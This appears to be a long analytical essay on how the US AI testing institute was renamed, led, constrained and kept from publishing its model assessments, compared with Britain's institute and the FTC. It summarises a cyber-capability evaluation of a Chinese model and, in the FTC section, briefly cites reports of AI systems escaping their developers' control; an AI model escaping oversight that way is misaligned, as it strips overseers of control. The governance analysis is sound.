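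The new term is likely to cause some confusion. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* points out. But the order keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the new term applies even to spam filters. Anyone who tracks the institute's work will also have to search for both the old and new terms, because the order does not require agencies to change older documents.

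The order could still have practical effects later. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and any matching changes to existing laws. If Congress replaced the old definition with one that covered only the most capable systems, laws about AI might no longer apply to simpler software that screens job applicants or loan requests.

### Britain's change from safety to security

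The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the American change. According to Fortune, the government said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation through AI. The institute kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and added a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

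Britain and the United States dropped much the same subjects within a few months of each other, though Britain had a Labour government and the United States a Republican one. The Trump administration's campaign against "woke" AI therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But the two decisions may not have been independent, since Britain may have wanted to stay close to Washington. At a summit in Paris days before the British announcement, Vice President JD Vance called for less AI regulation, and both countries refused to sign the summit's declaration.

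The two governments differed more in what they added. Britain gave its institute new work on crimes against members of the public, while the United States gave CAISI a role in international competition, including resisting other countries' rules.

### How to tell a label from a real change

A government can easily rename an institute, so a new name is weak evidence of a new mission. How the institute uses its staff time and money is much better evidence, because both are scarce. An outside observer can compare the institute's budget, the subjects it tests, its staff's skills and its publications before and after the renaming. If none of these changes much, the government has changed only the name. If the subjects and publications change while the budget and skills hold steady, the government has redirected the institute. If the budget or skills fall, the institute has also lost capacity.

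The "before" period must begin before March 2025, when NIST rewrote its partners' instructions, because a comparison that started in June would treat the rewritten version as the original. Waiting about a year also helps, because reports that appear soon after a renaming may describe tests from before it. Some changes will have nothing to do with the government. A testing institute would examine more AI agents in 2026 than in 2024 under any president, because companies are selling more of them.

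The budget stayed flat when AISI became CAISI. The evidence on staff is incomplete, but Paul Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, so the institute had not replaced its safety specialists with trade officials.

The institute's subjects changed less than its new task list suggests, and the main addition was Chinese AI. AISI's joint test with UK AISI of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in late 2024, covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards, but not bias or disinformation. So AISI was already spending much of its testing effort on severe risks when the new administration told it to focus on them.

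The June 2025 change redirected the institute, though it affected what the public could read more than what the testers could do. AISI had published results for leading American models. CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek's models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, that summer. The reason may be partly practical, since V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so CAISI needed nobody's permission to test them and had fewer trade secrets to protect. CAISI also published papers on statistical methods and on monitoring AI systems after release, and it continued working with UK AISI.

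The autumn 2026 change to CAISSI appears to be in name only. The tasks are the same, and the new guidance continues work that was already under way. CAISSI stopped releasing its regular model assessments, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. But the halt began in August, before Trump signed the order, so the new name cannot have caused it.

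Britain also partly redirected its much larger institute, but the institute kept working on some social questions. In December 2025, its researchers and their academic partners published a large study in *Science* on how well chatbots can change people's political opinions. That topic is close to disinformation, which the government had said would no longer be a focus. An institute with spare resources can interpret its mission broadly, and the American one probably has less room to do so.

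### A narrower focus or an abandoned public?

Supporters of the June 2025 change think it sensibly focuses the institute on the worst dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the attention to security vulnerabilities and model evaluation as a sign that the administration understood that "innovation and security must go hand in hand." A team with $10 million a year cannot test for everything. If it misses a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, many people could die, and few other organizations can do that kind of testing.

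Carvao (2025) sees a turn away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. On this view, the losers are people whom AI harms in ordinary ways, for example through a biased hiring tool or a fake video. Such harms are usually smaller than a biological attack, but they are already happening and can often be demonstrated. It is easier to measure whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men than whether a chatbot would help a novice grow a pathogen. The administration therefore cannot justify its choice of subjects by measurability alone and has to argue that the risks it kept are more severe or that the ones it dropped are not the institute's responsibility.

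The supporters' account better fits the evidence on the institute's own testing, since AISI had already concentrated on severe risks and CAISI continued that work. Carvao's criticism is more convincing for the rest of NIST's AI work. A small team has to choose among tests, but deleting "AI fairness" from a list of welcome skills, or "misinformation" from a set of voluntary guidelines, saves no testing time. Anti-discrimination laws still apply to lenders and employers that use AI, but the agencies that enforce those laws need reliable ways to measure discrimination by software. A national measurement agency is an obvious place to develop those methods.

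## Appointments, dismissals and vacancies

The head of a testing institute decides which models to examine first, negotiates with developers for access and recruits specialists. A government can therefore change how the institute works by changing who runs it, even if the budget, staff and mission stay the same. It can choose a leader for loyalty, remove one whose associations it dislikes, or leave the post vacant or filled by an acting official.

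### How a government can use the top job

A loyal director rarely needs instructions because she already knows what the president would like. She can drop an awkward test from the schedule without an order, and outsiders see only an ordinary decision about priorities. But a director whom the White House trusts may get money and cooperation that a stranger would not. The main drawback of requiring loyalty is that it shrinks the pool of candidates. Suppose 20 people are able and willing to lead a team that tests frontier models, and the White House would accept only five of them. If politics and skill are unrelated, the best candidate has only a one in four chance of being among those five.

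When a government dismisses someone for an association, such as a former employer or a party membership, doing the job well does not protect them. Everyone with a similar background also learns that they could be dismissed. This matters more in AI testing than in most fields because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a few companies.

If the post is empty, staff can continue existing work. But an acting head often has another full-time job, and developers may hesitate to make long-term arrangements with someone who could be gone in a month. An acting official who wants the permanent job also has a reason to please whoever makes the appointment. Many vacancies have innocent causes, such as slow recruitment or better pay elsewhere. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 generally limits acting service to 210 days, but only in posts that require Senate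 confirmation. The institute's directorship does not, so an acting director can stay indefinitely.

### Burns, Fall and Raman

AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after a year in the post, about two weeks after Trump took office. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she announced her departure herself, and it mentioned no pressure on her to go.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, a science official from the first Trump administration. In a letter to Lutnick published in August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, put Burns's tenure at four days (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

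*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article says the change came while Burns was still being onboarded. An earlier version said that he would leave CAISI, but this was corrected. MeriTalk relays a harsher account from The Washington Post, without naming the Post's sources, that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

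The two accounts can be reconciled, because a new employee can be four days into a job and still be onboarding. They differ mainly on the motive, which the department's statement did not give. The circumstances favor the Post's explanation. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply chain risk. However, the administration was not hostile to Anthropic in every respect, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using one of the company's models at the time.

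If the Post is right, Burns's removal was a purge in the strict sense, though of only one person. The administration could have defended it by citing a conflict of interest. Federal ethics rules generally keep new officials out of matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless the agency authorizes them to take part, and it would be awkward for CAISI's director to stay out of every test of Anthropic's models. But this was just as true when the department chose Burns, and his employment history was no secret.

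Fall is a poor example of a loyalist without qualifications. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, lists senior research posts at the Office of Naval Research and the Department of Energy, where he directed the Office of Science, and three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. None of these jobs was in testing frontier models. Just before moving to CAISI, he was a senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce, so he was also close to the department's leadership.

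Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation but gave no details of the circumstances, Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April announcement gives little support to this claim. It called Fall the center's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, and the statement that Mitchell quotes does not mention an interim arrangement.

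Khanna's letter cites press reports that the White House also ousted Fall, but elsewhere it says he resigned. The evidence is too weak to call his departure a purge, and nobody has reported an association that would explain it.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Commerce chose Burns and then replaced him | Unnamed sources and an unnamed official, in Mitchell; a department spokesman confirmed only Fall's selection |
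| Burns lost the job because of his past at Anthropic | The Washington Post, through MeriTalk, with no source named |
| Fall resigned | A named Commerce spokesperson, in Axios |
| Fall's appointment was always temporary | An unnamed Commerce official, in Axios |
| The White House ousted Fall | Press reports cited in Khanna's letter |
| NIST's director became acting head | A named Commerce spokesperson, in Axios |

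Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's much larger parent agency, NIST, took over as the institute's acting head. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and had started at NIST on June 30, less than three weeks before Fall's resignation became public. As a Senate-confirmed official, he probably has more standing in Washington than a CAISI director would, but less time for the institute's work.

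In July, the department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks." On November 8, almost sixteen weeks later, the Associated Press reported that the institute, by then called CAISSI, still had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was still standing in.

Disorder in the White House may explain the delay as much as deliberate choice does. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that responsibility for AI there was changing hands in June. David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, had left, and Sriram Krishnan, another senior adviser, was about to. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, was taking part in AI policy that she had not usually handled, and the national cyber director had clashed with the Treasury secretary. Trump did not name a new czar until October, when he chose Jay Clayton, who was already director of national intelligence, as KUNR's *Trump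 names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported. With this much turnover, a search could stall even if everyone wanted the institute to have a leader.

Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that three testing chiefs left in about a year, but it names only Burns and Fall. If the third is Kelly, she left 17 months before Fall. A safer claim is that the institute lost two leaders in three months and then went without a permanent one.

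The Commerce Department had lost another technical leader in February 2026. Elizabeth Cannon ran its office for technology supply chains, which can investigate and ban foreign products that might help spies. She resigned after pressure from senior officials, according to press reports that two Democratic senators cited in a letter to Lutnick. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Warner Press Commerce Secretary Lutnick on Reportedly Pushing Out Key Officials* (2026) adds that the department had recently put one of her deputies on leave. The senators suspected that the administration wanted to placate China. Their evidence was circumstantial, chiefly that expected rules on Chinese drones and connected trucks had not appeared. If they are right, officials pushed Cannon out over policy, unlike Burns, who reportedly lost his job because of a former employer.

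### Who has legal protection

Until 2026, members of many federal commissions had legal protection against dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. Under the FTC's statute, a president could fire a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The commission has five seats, its members serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

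Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* quotes his letters as saying their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities," which is not a ground for removal in the statute. Slaughter sued. According to the ABA Journal, a district judge reinstated her and an appeals court agreed, but Chief Justice John Roberts suspended her reinstatement while the Supreme Court considered the case. The Journal describes the firings as part of a wider campaign to install loyalists.

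On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to remove those who exercise it for him. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* criticizes the ruling but quotes Roberts's argument that removable officials answer to the president, who answers to the people. Smith's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) welcomes the decision and stresses that it gives any president the same power.

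The Court left some room for exceptions. Roberts named the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as bodies that do not necessarily exercise executive power. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), he did not extend this to agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, where Trump has also fired Democratic members. In a separate ruling the same day, the Court found that the administration had failed to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook argue her case when Trump fired her for cause. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow.

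*Slaughter* changed nothing for CAISI's director, who could already be fired at will, but it matters for proposals to create a stronger body. If Congress set up a commission that could fine AI developers or block a release, the president could presumably fire its members at will too. A body that only tests and reports might argue that it exercises no executive power, but no court has yet considered that argument.

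Career civil servants have separate protections. Agencies normally have to give tenured employees notice and reasons before dismissing them, and the employees can appeal to an outside board. Schedule Policy/Career, a civil service category, removes most of these protections from career posts that influence policy. Trump created it as Schedule F in October 2020, Biden abolished it, and Trump restored it under its current name on his first day back in office. The Office of Personnel Management issued the final rule in February 2026. It had estimated that about 50,000 posts, or about 2 percent of the federal civilian workforce, would move into the category.

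The administration argues that people who shape policy should be accountable to the elected president and that agencies take too long to remove those who perform badly or resist lawful instructions. Trump's order requires employees to carry out his policies faithfully but not to support him personally or politically. Critics reply that this assurance means little to an employee who has nowhere to appeal. It is also unclear which staff at a testing institute the category would cover. A manager who decides what to test plausibly influences policy. The link is less obvious for an engineer who measures a model's hacking skill, though the agency could argue that she advises policymakers through her reports.

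Removals can also stop a body from acting. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance and other counterterrorism programs, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 it had four members. Trump removed the three Democrats, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, and the remaining Republican could not open new investigations or issue reports on the board's behalf. Two of the three sued. A district judge ruled for them in May 2025, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold, and after *Slaughter* they would have a much weaker case.

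CAISI has a single director and needs no quorum, so its staff can keep testing after the director leaves. A multi-member board may be harder for one person to control, but a president who can remove its members can also leave it without the quorum it needs to act.

### The FTC after the removals

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies even after its opposition commissioners were removed, which suggests that such removals do not simply weaken an agency. An FTC official confirmed the industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories to Reuters in September 2026 (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, Reuters, 2026).

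The removals reduced the FTC's independence but not its legal powers. It can still demand documents from companies and sue them. A president may be more willing to let an agency use such powers when he controls it. A one-party commission may also investigate competently, since career lawyers and technologists do most of the work.

It is harder to know whether the commission will treat companies fairly. The FTC has no Democratic commissioners to vote or publish a dissent if it lets one company off lightly or singles out another. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also has a part in promoting the industry whose laboratories his agency is investigating, because he joined the Super Intelligence Force that Trump created in October. KUNR reports that the group will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and try to keep the United States in the lead. It answers to Trump and Wiles, according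 to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The choice of targets is ambiguous. Anthropic has fought with the administration, so retaliation is possible, but the investigation also covers its competitors, and reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control gave any consumer protection agency a reason to investigate. The case is good evidence that a politicized regulator won't necessarily be passive. The FTC has kept its authority but lost independence. How it ends the investigation will be better evidence of how it uses that authority than its decision to open it.

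### What studies have measured

Nobody has measured how a change of leaders affects an AI testing institute, but political scientists and economists have measured the effects of political appointees, misaligned staff and turnover in other parts of government.

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) compared federal programs run by political appointees with those run by career managers. He used scores from George W. Bush's budget office, which graded programs out of 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results. Among roughly 600 programs, those run by appointees scored about five points lower after he adjusted for differences between programs and agencies. The appointees were better educated and had more varied careers, but neither was associated with higher scores. Experience in the same bureau and longer tenure were, and career managers had more of both.

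Presidents do not assign appointees at random, so some of the gap may reflect the kinds of programs appointees run. The grades also depended on the judgment of budget officials, but those officials worked for the president who had chosen the appointees, so they had no obvious reason to be biased against them.

The best evidence on the effects of political alignment comes from a study of federal officials who manage government contracts. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu 2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. These officials usually stay when the presidency changes hands, so the study could compare the same person under a president of her own party and one of the other party. When the official and the president were of different parties, delays were longer and cost overruns were about 8 percent higher, so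 a $100,000 overrun would become about $108,000.

Spenkuch and colleagues think the likely cause is morale, with people putting less effort into a mission they do not share. This partly supports presidents who want sympathetic staff. But the comparison holds the official's experience constant, and a president who replaced the official with a supporter would lose that experience. The study shows that disagreement does harm, and a government would have to weigh that against the harm of replacing people.

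Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) estimated a harm of that second kind in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*. In Brazil, mayors control the staffing of municipal schools. The researchers compared towns where the mayor's party had narrowly lost an election with towns where it had narrowly won. Such towns should otherwise be much alike, so later differences between their schools are probably due to the change of party. After a change, more headmasters and teachers were replaced, and test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil down to about the 47th or 48th percentile. Scores did not fall in schools outside the mayor's control, which is good evidence that the disruption came through the municipal government.

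### Why officials bother to become experts

These studies mostly measure how officials use their knowledge. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models mathematically why they acquire it. An official can spend effort to become an expert in her field, but the knowledge is useful only in that job. The legislature cannot simply buy expertise, so it offers her discretion, the freedom to use her own judgment about policy.

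Some officials, the "zealots," care about policy, and others, the "slackers," do not. Slackers have no reason to study because they don't value discretion. Zealots will study if they expect to keep their jobs and influence decisions.

A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how much tenure matters. Suppose an official keeps her job each year with probability p. She can then expect to use her knowledge for p + p² + p³ + ... = p/(1 − p) future years. That is nine years if p is 90 percent and 2.3 years if p is 70 percent. If p is 70 percent and her superiors also ignore her half the time, she can expect only about 1.2 years of influence. Training that takes three years of influence to be worthwhile makes sense in the first case but not in the other two.

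The model also poses a problem for defenders of neutral competence, because if only people who care about policy become experts, a government cannot have expert officials without strong views. AI testing probably attracts such people, since many who study dangerous capabilities do so because the dangers worry them. An administration that thinks these worries are exaggerated may be right that its testers do not share its outlook, but still be unable to find equally skilled testers who do.

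The model's assumption that expertise is useful only in government fits AI badly, because much of what a tester learns is also valuable to private laboratories. She may therefore study hard even if she expects to lose her government job. The model applies better to skills that only government can use, such as interpreting classified intelligence or knowing which agency can act on a finding.

### How far this applies to a small testing laboratory

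Lewis's result is most relevant to the choice of a director. In his data, long experience inside an agency was associated with better scores. Burns had worked at two frontier laboratories and Fall had run large government research programs, but neither had long experience inside CAISI. Few people could, because the institute was less than three years old. Lewis's findings therefore give little reason to prefer one over the other, but they do suggest that someone needed to stay long enough to learn the job.

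A five-point gap in program scores does not translate into a number of missed vulnerabilities. The budget office rewarded clear goals and good planning, and a testing team could do well on both and still miss a dangerous ability. The averages also come from hundreds of programs, while CAISSI is one small institute where one exceptional or bad leader could outweigh the usual pattern.

The procurement findings probably apply to some testers, who may work less hard for a government they think is ignoring the risks. But contract officials handle many similar contracts, so a drop in their effort shows up in cost overruns. A drop in effort would be harder to see in AI testing, because a tester who stops a day too early may miss a capability, and nobody would know until someone else found it.

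The Brazilian study is the weakest parallel, because new mayors replaced people throughout the schools, whereas the known changes at CAISI in 2026 were at the top. According to Khanna's letter, CAISI and UK AISI evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, the month Fall resigned, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. CAISI could evidently still test a major new model without a settled leader. It is harder to tell whether it kept testing at the same pace, because it stopped publishing its regular assessments in August.

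## Controlling what an institute publishes and whom it reports to

An AI testing institute can keep its experts, money and mission and still become ineffective. Officials above it can withhold its findings, make the important decisions without consulting it, or have its staff report to someone with a stake in the results. The testers may run the same tests as before, so figures on staff and spending would not reveal the change.

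Officials who withhold only some findings can mislead the public more than officials who withhold all of them. Suppose an institute tests 100 models and finds a serious flaw in 30. If officials publish all 70 clean results but only 10 of the 30 bad ones, only 12.5 percent of the 80 published reports describe a serious flaw, even though every report is accurate. Readers could detect the omission only if they knew the institute had tested another 20 models, so a public list of the models it tests is nearly as valuable as the results.

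The reporting line matters because whoever sees a finding first can ask for changes before anyone else sees the original. The head of a measurement agency mostly wants the measurement to be right. A White House adviser may want that too, but must also consider the president's standing and relations with the company concerned.

### The web page, the June order and the halt to publication

In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a June 9 Wall Street Journal report, says White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI. Neither outlet suggests that the agreements ended, but the public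 lost an official statement of whose models the institute would test.

Trump signed the order on June 2. It invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump worried that this would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA in charge of a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a June 26 letter from Senator Budd's office (2026).

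The order gave the Commerce Department, and so CAISI, only a consultative role in developing this process. It did not forbid CAISI from testing models, but the Journal's unnamed sources said some officials complained that it assigned a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House national security memo published the same week mentioned security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats.

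The Journal's sources also said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the order into effect. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, replying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats this account but relies on the Journal, so it is not independent confirmation. The best corroboration is the Associated Press's finding in November that the institute was still not publishing its assessments, although the instruction had sounded temporary.

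### The decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on sensitive technology, told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then took the models offline. The new classified testing process could hardly have begun by then, so the government acted on other information.

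The Brennan Center reports that a company other than Anthropic seems to have warned the government that foreign adversaries could get around the restrictions on Anthropic's models finding software flaws. That company was probably Amazon, because Axios reports that Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities involved, and CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. But Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence. It attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access,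 while Fall held technical meetings with the company and officials.

Transformer and Axios differ on how much Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mattered. Transformer gives him a smaller role, while Axios describes the episode as his return to influence and quotes a senior official who praised him. Both may be right, since Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic but could have done so after others had made the decision. Neither account gives the institute in his department a large role.

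The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision too, but gives less detail about it. Test results can influence an argument without anyone crediting them, so CAISI may have had more influence than outsiders could see.

Even so, CAISI only advised the people who made the decisions. This had always been its legal position, but who had a say mattered much more once the government itself began to restrict and delay leading models in June.

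### What stopped and what continued

On July 23, six weeks after the Journal's report, NIST posted the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model that Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. The posting seems to contradict the report that CAISI had to stop publishing.

In one test from the assessment, Kimi K3 received 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tried to turn them into working attacks. It scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest openly available model at such work. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, which the most capable models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

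In another test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. CAISI therefore also published a measure of how dangerous leading American models could be with their safeguards switched off.

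The administration had several possible reasons to allow an exception. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 within days, so its abilities would not stay secret. UK AISI also had the results and might have published them anyway. The finding that a Chinese model trailed American ones also suited the administration. It is unclear which of these reasons mattered, but any of them could explain the July assessment even if the June report was correct. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, another openly available Chinese model, also appeared that summer and may have been tolerated in the same way.

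The Kimi K3 assessment covered fewer subjects than CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which also tested software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. The narrower scope is poor evidence of interference, because UK AISI and CAISI say Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which cyber tests they could run, and they call their results preliminary.

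| Activity | What happened after the June instruction |
|---|---|
| Testing models and advising other agencies | Continued, according to unnamed sources of the Journal and Transformer |
| Public assessments of particular models | Officials reportedly ordered a halt in June; the Kimi K3 assessment appeared in July; the halt was still in force in November |
| Guidance and papers on how to test | Continued, with new guidance in November |

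The Associated Press's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The center stopped publishing only its reports on how particular models performed, which are also the ones most likely to embarrass a company. Accounts that date the halt to August probably count from the Kimi K3 assessment, which NIST updated on August 12.

### Secret rules for testing

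The White House says that on August 1 it finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but it has not published the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that officials have described it only in general terms and have not disclosed which companies take part or what law authorizes it. Allen's organization, Protect Democracy, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on September 1.

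The White House argued that some of the tests concern national security and may involve classified information. A spokesperson also defended withholding the unclassified parts, telling reporters that the government need not "broadcast them to everyone" just because they are unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This second claim is much broader, since it would cover any document that officials prefer to keep private.

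In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request. But on October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the little-known blog Bot Mutiny, reports that the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, citing national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of advice to the president, among other grounds.

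The framework is apparently only seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" whom the government had cleared to use a model before its release. The earliest is dated June 25, so if this description is accurate, the government was already influencing which customers got early access more than a month before it finished the framework. Allen's claim that the executive branch now chooses these customers may go too far. The lists of trusted partners reportedly drew on customer lists submitted to the government, so the companies may have proposed the names.

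The Commerce Department also weakened a policy that might have helped CAISI testers challenge the suppression of their results. On August 19 it revised the scientific integrity policy that covers all its agencies. The department removed the ban on political interference, along with commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, according to a letter to Lutnick that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. The revision came one day after the Census Bureau published a disputed report on voting by noncitizens, so it probably had nothing to do with AI. But a letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026) lists NIST among the agencies that depend on such safeguards.

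### Closer to the White House

In October, Trump put a new group outside the Commerce Department at the center of AI policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that he announced the group after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is also director of national intelligence, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has a leading role. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that these choices frame model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

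Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5, which will work with Clayton to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organizations and fraud. This work is different from testing whether an American model is safe, but a powerful new coordinator could still decide whose tests the president hears about.

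On November 8, the Associated Press reported that officials at the institute, by then called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the discussions. The report does not name the office, so it does not establish that CAISSI now answers to Clayton. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISSI and pointed instead to the Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his science advisers.

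No law appears to prevent such an arrangement. The Associated Press calls CAISSI an independent division of the Commerce Department, but Congress has not made it independent. An informal arrangement is also hard to trace. CAISSI's staff still formally answer to NIST. Congress can question the commerce secretary about their work, but he may not know what they have told the White House. Records of advice to the president are also harder to obtain than ordinary agency records, as the dispute over the framework illustrates.

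There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISSI finding. Critics told the Associated Press that this could happen, and the new arrangement would make it easier. But a request to keep the White House informed could also be harmless, especially while the institute has no permanent director to speak for it.

### The case for secrecy and central control

The administration has a serious reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could show attackers which safeguards fail or which model is most worth stealing. But testers can publish a score without the method behind it, or wait until the developer has fixed the flaw. The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, gives success rates but no working attacks. The danger justifies editing or delaying some reports, but it is a weak reason to stop the whole series.

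The Pentagon has gone further by taking offline all public reports from the office that checks whether new weapons work, including some that had been available for years. An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). AI may well make this easier, but the same argument could apply to almost any public document, and the office has a legal duty to publish its annual reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also ordered reductions that cut the office's staff by about 74 percent, which makes it harder to believe that security was the only motive.

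Central control might also speed up decisions. A company may want to release a model within weeks, and an official who can settle disputes between agencies could save much of that time. But the events of June support this argument only weakly. The White House was closely involved, yet Cairncross and Bessent clashed over who should lead, and the government acted against Anthropic before its own testing process was ready. A single person in charge might have done better, and Clayton may fill that role.

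Some supporters think that working closely with the White House would give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. UK AISI's example offers some support for this. According to Transformer, UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director once worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISI, despite having no power to regulate companies. But it also publishes research, so an institute does not have to stop publishing to influence ministers. CAISI's budget had not increased by November.

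Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt in a letter his office released. He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed with the administration that the government should protect critical infrastructure, but he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" and work alongside the NSA. He argued that CAISI's public reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, and that open findings helped private researchers build better tests.

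Budd's argument is strong for reports on Chinese models, which made up most of CAISI's public assessments. The halt therefore withheld information that would often have helped American companies. His argument applies less obviously to a report of flaws that embarrass an American developer, although American customers need to know about those flaws too.

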